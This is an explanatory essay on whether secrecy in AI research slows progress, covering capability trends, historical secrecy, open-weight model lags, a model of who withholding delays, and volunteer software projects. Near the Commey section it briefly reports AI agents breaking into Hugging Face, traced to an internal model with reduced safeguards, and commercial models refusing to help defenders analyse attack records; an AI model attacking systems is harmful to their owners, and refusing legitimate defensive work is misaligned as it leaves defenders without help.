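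The developer's own advantage, which the study calls "secret sauce", doesn't have to be secret. It includes anything that makes one company consistently more efficient than another, such as better engineers. Microsoft needs only about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers need to reach the same score, yet anyone can download its Phi models. The study leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It relies on outside estimates of the compute behind some large closed models, but the main results hold without those estimates.

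Much of the improvement may have come from data rather than algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the open model recipes of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the open datasets of the same years, using fairly small models. They found that better datasets accounted for most of the gain. The 2019 dataset held about 9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, open datasets drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the text most likely to improve a model. The size of the effect is disputed, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than about threefold.

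Developers say less about their training data than about almost anything else. If data matters as much as Patel and Han's result suggests, companies are withholding one of the most valuable parts of their work. A paper that describes only the model's design would then help competitors much less than it seems to. But all the datasets in the comparison were public, so open research on data was making rapid progress too.

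### Progress sped up while disclosure fell

AI progress sped up after the leading developers stopped describing their models, when it should have slowed down if secrecy slows progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tracks the highest score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines that meet in April 2024 fit the record best, with the top score rising by about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

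The acceleration is probably real, although the estimate is based on only 17 record-setting models. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the increase in speed is 1.3 to 3.1 times. Two lines fit the data better than one in 80–90% of repeated samples, depending on the statistical criterion, but Epoch did not test them against a smooth exponential curve. Another Epoch analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability. The pace has also held since then, and Epoch estimates it at 14 points a year from September 2024 into 2026.

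But the index has no comparison group, such as an AI industry that kept publishing and had the same money and chips. Choosing different dates can also reverse the conclusion. OpenAI stopped describing its models in detail with GPT-4 in March 2023, and over the next thirteen months the top score rose by only about 1.5 points, from 125.8 to 127.3. Neither that period nor the years that followed are sound evidence of how secrecy affects progress, especially as GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in each direction.

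Epoch links the acceleration to reasoning models and to greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. The estimated break falls five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 because the method uses two lines that have to meet. When scores jump, the second line must start climbing before the jump.

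Reasoning models are the strongest example for the view that secrecy does little harm. OpenAI found the approach and released models that used it without publishing how it had trained them, so a company that disclosed little produced what may be the largest advance of the period. But in January 2025, DeepSeek published how it had trained its own reasoning model, so a working method was available to other developers for most of the faster period.

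Other causes of progress were growing at the same time. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. AI also began to help with AI research. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, according to Globaia. That help came too late to explain a break in 2024, but it may have kept the pace up since.

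Because many things affect progress at once, secrecy could have slowed the field noticeably without making the index fall. Suppose more money, more chips and better training would together have made progress 2.3 times as fast, and secrecy cut that rate by 20%. Progress would still be about 1.84 times as fast as before, almost exactly what Epoch measured.

The harm from secrecy may also be delayed. Developers were still using the transformer and other ideas from the open years throughout the period the index covers, so they had not yet run short of published ideas. In Williams's and Gross's studies, the effects of restricted access outlasted the restrictions, in Gross's case by about fifteen years. The index rules out the version of the argument in which the frontier stalls soon after leading companies stop publishing, but it can't show whether secrecy slows the field by a fifth or not at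 all.

Such claims have also become harder to check from outside. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement about Anthropic much more than is ideal.

### How much of this applies to AI

The historical studies all found that people built less on earlier work when they could not freely use it. But very early disclosure can also reduce effort and variety, as the contest showed, so publishing everything immediately isn't always the fastest policy. The figures of 15% for wartime patents and 20–30% for genes apply to particular inventions and genes. The effect on a whole field is probably smaller, because researchers move to other problems.

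No study gives an equivalent figure for AI, but a rough estimate is possible for a leading developer. If its compute grows 4.1-fold a year, it needs about 17 months of that growth to match the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues credit to progress shared across the field. A developer that had missed all the shared progress would therefore be about 17 months behind. Publication accounts for only part of that gap, but the calculation also leaves out the lasting value of older papers.

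Because compute is scarce, openness will probably bring newcomers mainly into areas of AI that need less of it, such as smaller models and new applications, and add fewer competitors at the frontier. When the mice became easier to use, new researchers could enter the area with an ordinary laboratory, but a new AI company can read every published paper and still lack the chips to build a leading model.

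Published methods may help the largest developers most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20 at the tiny scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with a factor of thousands at the frontier. Anyone could read the transformer paper, but companies with huge data centres benefited far more from it. This fits the argument that owners of complementary assets can profit from ideas they give away. It also qualifies the claim that openness mainly helps followers, which holds better for a follower with plenty of chips than for a small team.

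Duplicated research is more wasteful when compute is scarce, because each repeated experiment uses chips that could have tested something new. Barnett (2025) estimated the compute used to develop published innovations in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, and warns that his figures are a lower bound because papers tend to leave out failed experiments. A developer that reads about a successful method also avoids repeating those failures. Laboratories could save one another still more compute by publishing what didn't work, and they would lose less by revealing that than by revealing what did.

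Results from the largest experiments may be the most valuable to share. Improvements that grow with compute can look unimpressive on small models, and some might even make small models worse. A university group that can only afford to test small models could discover such an improvement and abandon it. Only a developer with enough compute to test the idea at scale can find out that it works, and if that developer keeps the result secret, groups with fewer chips can't rediscover it.

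## How long secrets last and whom they delay

A developer that keeps a result secret gains a lead that lasts until competitors have the same result. They may get it through a leak or theft, or infer it from the developer's public actions, such as the products it sells or the subjects it stops publishing on. They may also discover it independently, which security cannot prevent.

Some groups can use more of these routes than others, so the same secret can delay one group by years and another hardly at all. An intelligence service can recruit an employee, for example, while a hospital's IT department has to wait until somebody publishes.

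### Nuclear fission

In December 1938, experiments in Berlin showed that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, realised that if each split released further neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, not to publish such results. That spring Joliot-Curie's group published its measurements of the extra neutrons anyway, and one group publishing was enough to defeat Szilard's plan. Within weeks German physicists had written to their government about nuclear explosives, and officials had held a first meeting on uranium in Berlin.

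Szilard had more success once the war had begun. A history of classification from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, quoted by Mark and Scher (2025) in *Governing AI R&D*, describes him as perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940. Probably the most important withheld paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The reactors physicists were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well, and the Americans built their reactors with it.

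German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. According to the Oak Ridge history, their programme "might have been significantly different" if they had seen the American result.

The withheld paper may well have delayed a German reactor, but it is hard to credit it with stopping a German bomb. In 1941 another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities such as boron could explain the bad result, so the Germans had a chance to correct the mistake. The army still preferred heavy water, partly because very pure graphite would have been expensive and Germany controlled the Norwegian plant that made heavy water. In 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never built the huge factories needed to make one. Mark and Scher themselves point out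 that the underlying science was already public and that a weapon depended on infrastructure.

The absence of papers was also a clue that secret work was under way. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals for responses to his own work on fission and noticed that American papers on the subject had stopped. He correctly concluded from the journals alone that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin. His letter probably mattered less than it does in the popular account, because Soviet agents had already reported on the British bomb project in 1941.

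Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941 and began passing its results to the Soviet Union. He moved to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944, and the next year he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy. By common estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two, but the country still had to find uranium and build reactors itself.

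Wartime secrecy therefore worked best against people without spies. Germany had able physicists but no source inside the American project, so it never learned the graphite result. The Soviet Union had several sources, so secrecy delayed it little. The American public had no source either, and a few officials made the decisions about the bomb without public involvement.

### Public-key cryptography

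Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to agree on a secret key. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realised in about 1970 that this was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974.

Academics who knew nothing of this work soon caught up. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ had been about six years ahead on the idea, four on Cocks's method and two on Williamson's. It made little use of its lead, while the public versions later protected online shopping and banking.

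As far as anyone knows, nobody leaked or stole anything. Many people wanted to solve the problem, and they could work on it with pencil and paper. An atomic bomb needed factories as well as ideas, so a country that knew only the physics was still far from having one. AI methods fall somewhere in between, because an idea may be simple but testing it on a large model takes a lot of compute.

GCHQ did not reveal its work until 1997, so for twenty years outsiders had the methods without knowing that anyone had found them earlier. We should be cautious about concluding from famous examples that secrets never last, because we only know about the ones that came out.

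### How AI secrets get out

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It kept the training method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but it said that the model had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and gave better answers when it spent longer thinking. Competitors then knew that the approach worked and roughly what to try.

DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024 and released R1 and its method in January 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning problems, calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model. R1 came out four months after o1-preview, whereas an open-weight model had taken more than a year to match GPT-4.

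Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one, may also explain such speed. It can transfer some of the better model's abilities without revealing how its developer produced them. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done this. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text generated by those models. The denial is plausible for o1, because OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that DeepSeek would have wanted to copy.

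The accusation came up again in 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had distilled Anthropic's technology. The Decoder treated the weak results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber tests as support for his claim. Distillation could explain those results, because closed models refuse many requests to write attack code, and a model trained on their answers might be weak at the same tasks. But a company that trained its own model and cared more about other tasks could get the same results. Account records showing who sent which questions would be much better evidence, but outsiders can't see them.

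Distillation requires access to the better model, so competitors can't copy the answers of one that its developer uses only internally.

Employees carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and in 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Departing staff will remember which experiments failed, even if the company forbids them to take its documents.

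Taking a company's confidential documents is a crime. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was involved with Chinese technology companies.

Weights can leak much more completely than methods. An engineer who changes jobs takes only part of what the old employer knows, but anyone who copies the weights has the whole model, as happened when someone leaked Meta's first Llama model.

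Leading companies rarely stay far ahead of one another, even though they publish little about their best models. Between 5 and 19 February 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a model that scores between 155.3 and 156.6 on the Epoch AI index. At the recent pace of progress, the frontier advances by that 1.3-point difference in about five weeks. The scores could be this close because the companies learn each other's secrets, find the same things independently, or rely mostly on compute that they all have.

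### How far open-weight models trail

Someone without a research laboratory usually has to wait for an open-weight model that matches the closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

For each day in the period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test whether a leading model was significantly better, Epoch repeatedly drew random samples from the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the samples.

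This is a lenient test. An open-weight model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still count as level, and uncertain scores make the test easier to pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the stricter test, it was at least five months behind at release.

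The gap in points also supports the longer estimate. Open-weight models trailed by 8 points on average. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, it takes about seven months to gain 8.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures the lag for hacking skills alone and puts it at four to seven months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February.

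The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. AISI considers these simulations weaker evidence because it has only a few. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

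Other researchers have produced estimates using different tests:

- Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the results of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government.
- Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* covers an estimate by Mozilla, which campaigns for open models. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of the tasks that models can complete.
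- Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking skills.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts how many days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had reached earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What it measures | Lag |
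|---|---|---|---|
| May | Epoch AI | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| May | Digital Watch, on CAISI | CAISI's combined measure | About 8 months |
| July | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| September | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| September | Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |
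| December | Raschka | Earlier frontier scores | 93 days |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date. A single day's figure can mislead because the lag falls when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows until the next one catches up with a newer closed model.

These estimates don't show a clear trend. Epoch's figure was three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025, then rose to four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate fell from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025, but Barry's later estimate for hacking is near the top of AISI's new range.

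All these comparisons start from the release of a closed model, so they understate how far ahead its developer is. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that matched it, came out 16 months after that release but 23 months after the end of training. Open-weight developers also hold models back while they test them, so the gap between the developers may be less than 23 months. People who rely on downloading the weights still wait the full 23 months.

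Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. One is that the comparison leaves out unreleased models. Outsiders can't test OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, for example, so it can't raise the measured frontier. The other is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

Past lags also don't reliably predict how long a new lead will last. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of what it could do. By June, Uren (2026) was arguing in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had made such restrictions pointless.

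Test results from that summer suggest he spoke too soon. GLM-5.2 had matched February's models, but AISI warned that this did not show whether open-weight models would repeat April's jump. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was also well below the most recent of those closed models. Restricting Mythos still delayed others, though probably by months rather than years.

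### A model of who has to wait

Whether those months of delay make anyone safer depends on who is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to release the weights of an AI system useful for both attack and defence. If the laboratory withholds them, sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence services or organised criminals, can try to steal the weights, distil the system, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software, can do few of these things.

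In the model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If there are several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose an adversary would need five years on average to steal a system and two years to develop an equivalent. The rates are 0.2 and 0.5 per year, for a total of 0.7, so the average wait is about 17 months. Perfect protection against theft would lengthen the average wait only to two years.

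If the laboratory releases the weights, everyone has the capability immediately, so release helps each group in proportion to its chance of still lacking a substitute. Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking one, compared with 50% for a defender. If the system is equally useful to both, withholding it hurts defenders more than it hurts the adversaries it was meant to stop.

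This alone does not justify release. The model also includes opportunistic attackers, who would download a system but never steal or build one. Their rate of finding substitutes is close to zero, so they gain almost the full capability when the weights are released. Most of the outside small groups that people worry about are probably in this category. Release can also favour attackers if a system is much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the system, so release helps them slightly more than it helps defenders.

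A laboratory could instead give selected defenders a head start and publish the weights later. This works only if the defenders have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's main assumptions, μ is 2.5 and λ is 0.95, so a one-year head start has about a 70% chance of working. If defenders are slower and adversaries faster, with rates of 0.5 and 4, the chance falls to 11%. Making the head start longer would barely help, because the adversaries would usually find a substitute first.

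Commey then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with built-in safeguards did best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. When Commey allowed a wider range of assumptions, controlled access did best in 32% of combinations. It did best when opportunistic misuse was severe and adversaries were slow to find substitutes.

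### Testing the model's assumptions

A constant rate is reasonable for theft or leaks, which could happen on any day, but less so for building an equivalent system. At a rate of 0.95 a year, an adversary has about an 8% chance of obtaining a substitute in the first month, when a team starting from nothing might still be collecting data. Short delays may therefore work better than the model implies against adversaries who have to build their own system.

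In the model, the time adversaries take to find a substitute is also independent of the time defenders take. But anyone could download R1 on the day it came out. If most people catch up through open-weight releases, the advantage secrecy gives adversaries lasts only until the next strong release.

But defenders may not be able to run what they download. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware describes a Mozilla chart on which the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within about a year. So a volunteer with one good graphics card may wait several months longer for the same capability than a state with a data centre.

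Most importantly, nobody has measured the rates at which adversaries and defenders get adequate substitutes. Commey lists six quantities that the model requires but the evidence does not provide, including how long this takes for sophisticated adversaries and for ordinary defenders. Adversaries are plausibly faster, but the argument reverses if they are not. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release would add 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' expected capability after a year as to the defenders'.

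An incident in July 2026 shows how restrictions can delay defenders. AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey draws only limited conclusions from the incident, because the obstacle was the safeguards on hosted models and nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the work or how much GLM-5.2 helped.

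The model covers finished weights. A secret training method delays a different group, mainly organisations that have plenty of compute but lack the idea. Similarly, the graphite result mattered to Germany because the country had the scientists and materials to start building a reactor.

Withholding a system also doesn't delay anyone who works at the laboratory that built it. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack mainly to an internal research model that it was testing with reduced safeguards. Commey allows for some dangers of this kind by including harm from controlled access itself, for example through a security breach or political capture, but sets that harm to zero in the main example. Across the 2,048 combinations, controlled access was the best policy in 26% of cases when this harm was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 13% when it was in the highest.

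## How volunteer networks and institutions build software

Most outsiders wait for open-weight models from companies, which employ the engineers and pay for the chips. Volunteers could in principle build an advanced AI instead. The best evidence on whether they could organise such a project comes from ordinary software, which scattered and often unpaid people have written together for decades.

### Work that volunteers can share

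In a company, a manager decides what needs doing and pays someone to do it. In a volunteer network nobody can give orders, so people pick their own tasks. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler set out when this works. For Benkler (2002), in *Coase’s Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*, the limit is usually not a lack of pay, because a project that thousands of people might join needs only a little from each of them. The limit comes from the task, which has to meet three conditions:

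1. It splits into modules that people can work on independently.
2. Many of the modules are small enough for someone with a free evening to finish one.
3. Checking the finished pieces and merging them into the whole costs little.

An encyclopaedia meets all three. Someone can correct a date in the article on Portugal without reading any other article, and a second reader can check the correction in a minute. A novel meets none, since changing the murderer in chapter 2 means rewriting chapter 20.

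The third condition includes quality control, which means a project must be able to keep out bad contributions with little effort, according to EdTech Books' summary, *Coase's Penguin, or Linux and the Nature of the Firm*. When a task suits a network, people often know better than a manager which jobs they would do well. But Benkler also assumes that the necessary equipment is "widely distributed instead of concentrated", in the words of P2P Foundation's *Coase's Penguin*. That was true of most software in 2002, when a home computer was enough to write and test it.

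### Why more people can mean slower work

Fred Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he concluded that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule programmers now call Brooks's law. Newcomers have to be taught by people who are already behind schedule, and a larger group must spend more time coordinating.

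If everyone on a project must talk to everyone else, *n* people have

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

links between them. Each person has *n* − 1 colleagues, and halving the total avoids counting each pair twice. Ten people have 45 links and a hundred have 4,950, so ten times as many people need 110 times as many conversations.

A hierarchy removes most of these links. Suppose the hundred people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams. Each team has 45 links and the ten leaders have another 45 among themselves, for a total of 495. But this reduction depends on the design of the software. If one team's changes keep breaking another team's code, members of both teams will have to talk to each other directly, so modularity matters to companies as well as to volunteers.

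### Who builds Linux

Linux is the standard example of what a network can build. It is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and shares it among programs. Linus Torvalds started it in 1991 as a student in Helsinki and invited others to improve it. It now runs on Android phones, most web servers and the world's fastest supercomputers.

The number of contributors to the Linux kernel is still growing. Version 7.3, released in October 2026, contained 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers, including 807 first-time contributors, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More*. All three figures are records. If each of those developers had to talk to all the others, they would need about 4.6 million one-to-one lines of communication.

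Most of the work, however, is paid. Jonathan Corbet of the Linux news site LWN traces who employs the developers behind each kernel release. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) attributed 4.2% of the changes in version 7.0, released in April 2026, to people working without an employer. He could not establish who employed the developers behind another 11.7%. Even if all of those developers were volunteers, unpaid contributors would account for less than 16% of the changes.

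Volunteers used to contribute more to the Linux kernel. By LWN's count, they wrote 14.8% of the changes in version 3.2, released in January 2012, more than any single company. By 2016 they had fallen to third place, according to the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*.

Many companies pay for this work because they own assets that the software makes more valuable, such as hardware. The chip maker AMD contributed 17.2% of the lines changed in version 7.0. The company gives this code away, but much of it makes Linux work with the graphics chips that AMD sells.

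Linux also has a hierarchy. A contributor sends a change to the maintainer of the relevant part of the kernel, such as networking or sound. The maintainer can reject it, ask for improvements or accept it with a formal sign-off. Torvalds then merges the maintainers' collections of changes into the official version.

A small number of people do much of this checking. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, counted sign-offs by people other than a change's author. Twenty people gave nearly half of these sign-offs, though 2,141 developers contributed to the release. Meta's employees wrote 2.6% of the changes but gave 11.8% of the sign-offs, the most of any employer. People without an employer gave 1.6%.

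Linux is part volunteer network and part institution. Anyone can submit a change, no company owns the project, and anyone who dislikes its direction can copy the code and develop their own version. But salaried engineers write most of the code, and a few maintainers, also mostly salaried, decide which changes to accept. The Linux Foundation, which technology companies fund, pays Linus Torvalds, who created Linux.

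Newcomers take up the maintainers' time and often don't stay. Corbet found that of 5,424 developers who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, 36% never appeared in another release and just under 20% were still contributing in 2025.

AI tools have made software changes much easier to write, but not to check. Each Linux release begins with a merge window, two weeks in which Torvalds accepts most of the new work. Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History* reports that the window for version 7.4, which closed in November 2026, brought in 19,671 changes, compared with a typical 13,000–14,000. It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge* reports that Torvalds mainly credits AI tools for the increase, though people often have to rewrite the patches the tools suggest.

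Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, said during the previous release that he and his colleagues were "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that between a third and a half of the networking changes lined up for the next version were low-priority work driven by AI, according to Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. The maintainers also use AI to review changes, but he said its help was limited. Linux has plenty of contributors, so its limit is now Benkler's third condition, the work of checking and merging changes.

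### Do more readers find more bugs?

In the late 1990s, the programmer Eric Raymond summed up one advantage of open code as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He named this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds. Two security failures show that the law is incomplete.

The first, Heartbleed, was a bug in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites. OpenSSL lets a computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one word, claim it was 64,000 characters long, and receive the word plus whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

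A volunteer wrote the code that contained OpenSSL's Heartbleed bug, and one of the project's main developers reviewed it. OpenSSL released the code in March 2012, and the bug remained in the publicly available code for two years. In spring 2014, a Google researcher and a team at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently discovered it within days of each other. OpenSSL had roughly one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Large companies that relied on OpenSSL began to fund it only after the bug became public.

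The other failure, in XZ Utils, was deliberate. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and in 2021 it had a single unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful patches. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. He eventually let Jia Tan publish releases.

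In February 2024 Jia Tan published a release of XZ with a hidden backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular key run commands on many servers. Most of the malicious code was inside compressed test files. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public repository, where reviewers would normally look. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer testing a database, noticed that remote logins were taking half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ and raised the alarm before the backdoor had reached most working servers.

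Raymond's law applies only to people who read the code. Suppose each careful reader has a 1% chance of noticing a flaw. A hundred independent readers will find it 63% of the time, but two will find it only 2% of the time, even if the code is open to millions. Heartbleed survived because very few people read OpenSSL's code, though millions used it. In the XZ case, the attacker had become one of the people responsible for checking the code.

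Neither case shows that closed code is safer. In 2020 intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a closed network-management program from the American company SolarWinds, and it went unnoticed for about nine months. Openness gave Jia Tan a way to insert a backdoor, but it also gave Freund the code he needed to trace a small delay back to it.

The law is even weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can check billions of weights by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. Outsiders may find problems by testing such a model, fine-tuning it and studying its internal workings, but these methods could all miss a flaw that appears only in rare circumstances.

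### Does the software resemble its builders?

In 1968 the programmer Melvin Conway argued that the systems an organisation designs copy its patterns of communication. If two teams rarely talk, the parts they build will interact only through a simple, fixed interface. Colleagues who share an office can build parts that depend on each other in complicated ways.

Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested this idea in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (2012). They paired open-source programs with commercial ones that did the same job, such as two spreadsheets or two operating systems. For each program, they mapped the dependencies between files, then calculated how much of the program a change to one file could affect, directly or indirectly. The open-source program was more modular in every pair, by up to a factor of eight.

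The sample was small, and the cause may run the other way, since a modular program is easier for volunteers to join. An earlier study of the Mozilla web browser by the same researchers suggests that a team can choose to make its program modular. Netscape, a software company, had built the browser's code privately and published it in 1998. The code was much less modular than Linux at first, but a deliberate redesign later that year made it more modular than Linux.

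Bostrom raises the same possibility for AI, that loosely connected groups might build more modular systems and centralised groups might build more tightly integrated ones. He worries that open projects miss better designs when they follow what he calls the "coral reef" approach, growing by many small additions. Such a project can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse.

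Linux's history somewhat supports this worry. In about 2004, programmers began adapting Linux for machines that must respond within a guaranteed time, such as industrial robots. This meant changing the way much of the kernel worked. The maintainers accept changes in pieces that must not break everything else, so the last essential part did not go in until 2024. A company with one boss might have ordered the redesign and accepted a year of broken software.

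But searching patiently for the best design has its own risks. In 1992 the computer scientist Andrew Tanenbaum told Torvalds that Linux was obsolete because it put most of its functions into one large program instead of several smaller ones. The Hurd, a free operating system begun in 1990, used the kind of design Tanenbaum preferred, but it still has very few users. Thousands of small improvements made Linux far more useful.

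### OpenCog and the attempt to build general AI in the open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. In 2008, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explained why they thought open development was probably safer.

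They distrust self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They expect a public project to draw on far more people's intelligence, and cite Linus's law to argue that public code gets more thorough criticism. Publishing a design also lets outside theorists find its flaws. A closed group offers less protection than it seems to, because someone may subvert its leaders, seize its work by force, or persuade a member to defect, as with Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos.

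Goertzel and Pitt favor openness but acknowledge that malicious people, including terrorists, could copy an open project and turn it into something destructive. They write that nobody really understands how societies absorb open knowledge of dangerous technologies, so nobody can weigh these risks rigorously. They call their preference an intuition and say that neither openness nor secrecy is a panacea.

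Their arguments are mostly about who should watch over an AGI project. On the separate question of whether a network could build one, OpenCog's record is discouraging. The project produced a database that stores knowledge as a web of connected concepts, and programs for reasoning and learning. Researchers used these in virtual characters, robots and the analysis of biological data. The developers later decided to rebuild the system almost from scratch as OpenCog Hyperon and released an early version in 2024. By 2026 no OpenCog system had come close to the general abilities of the leading language models.

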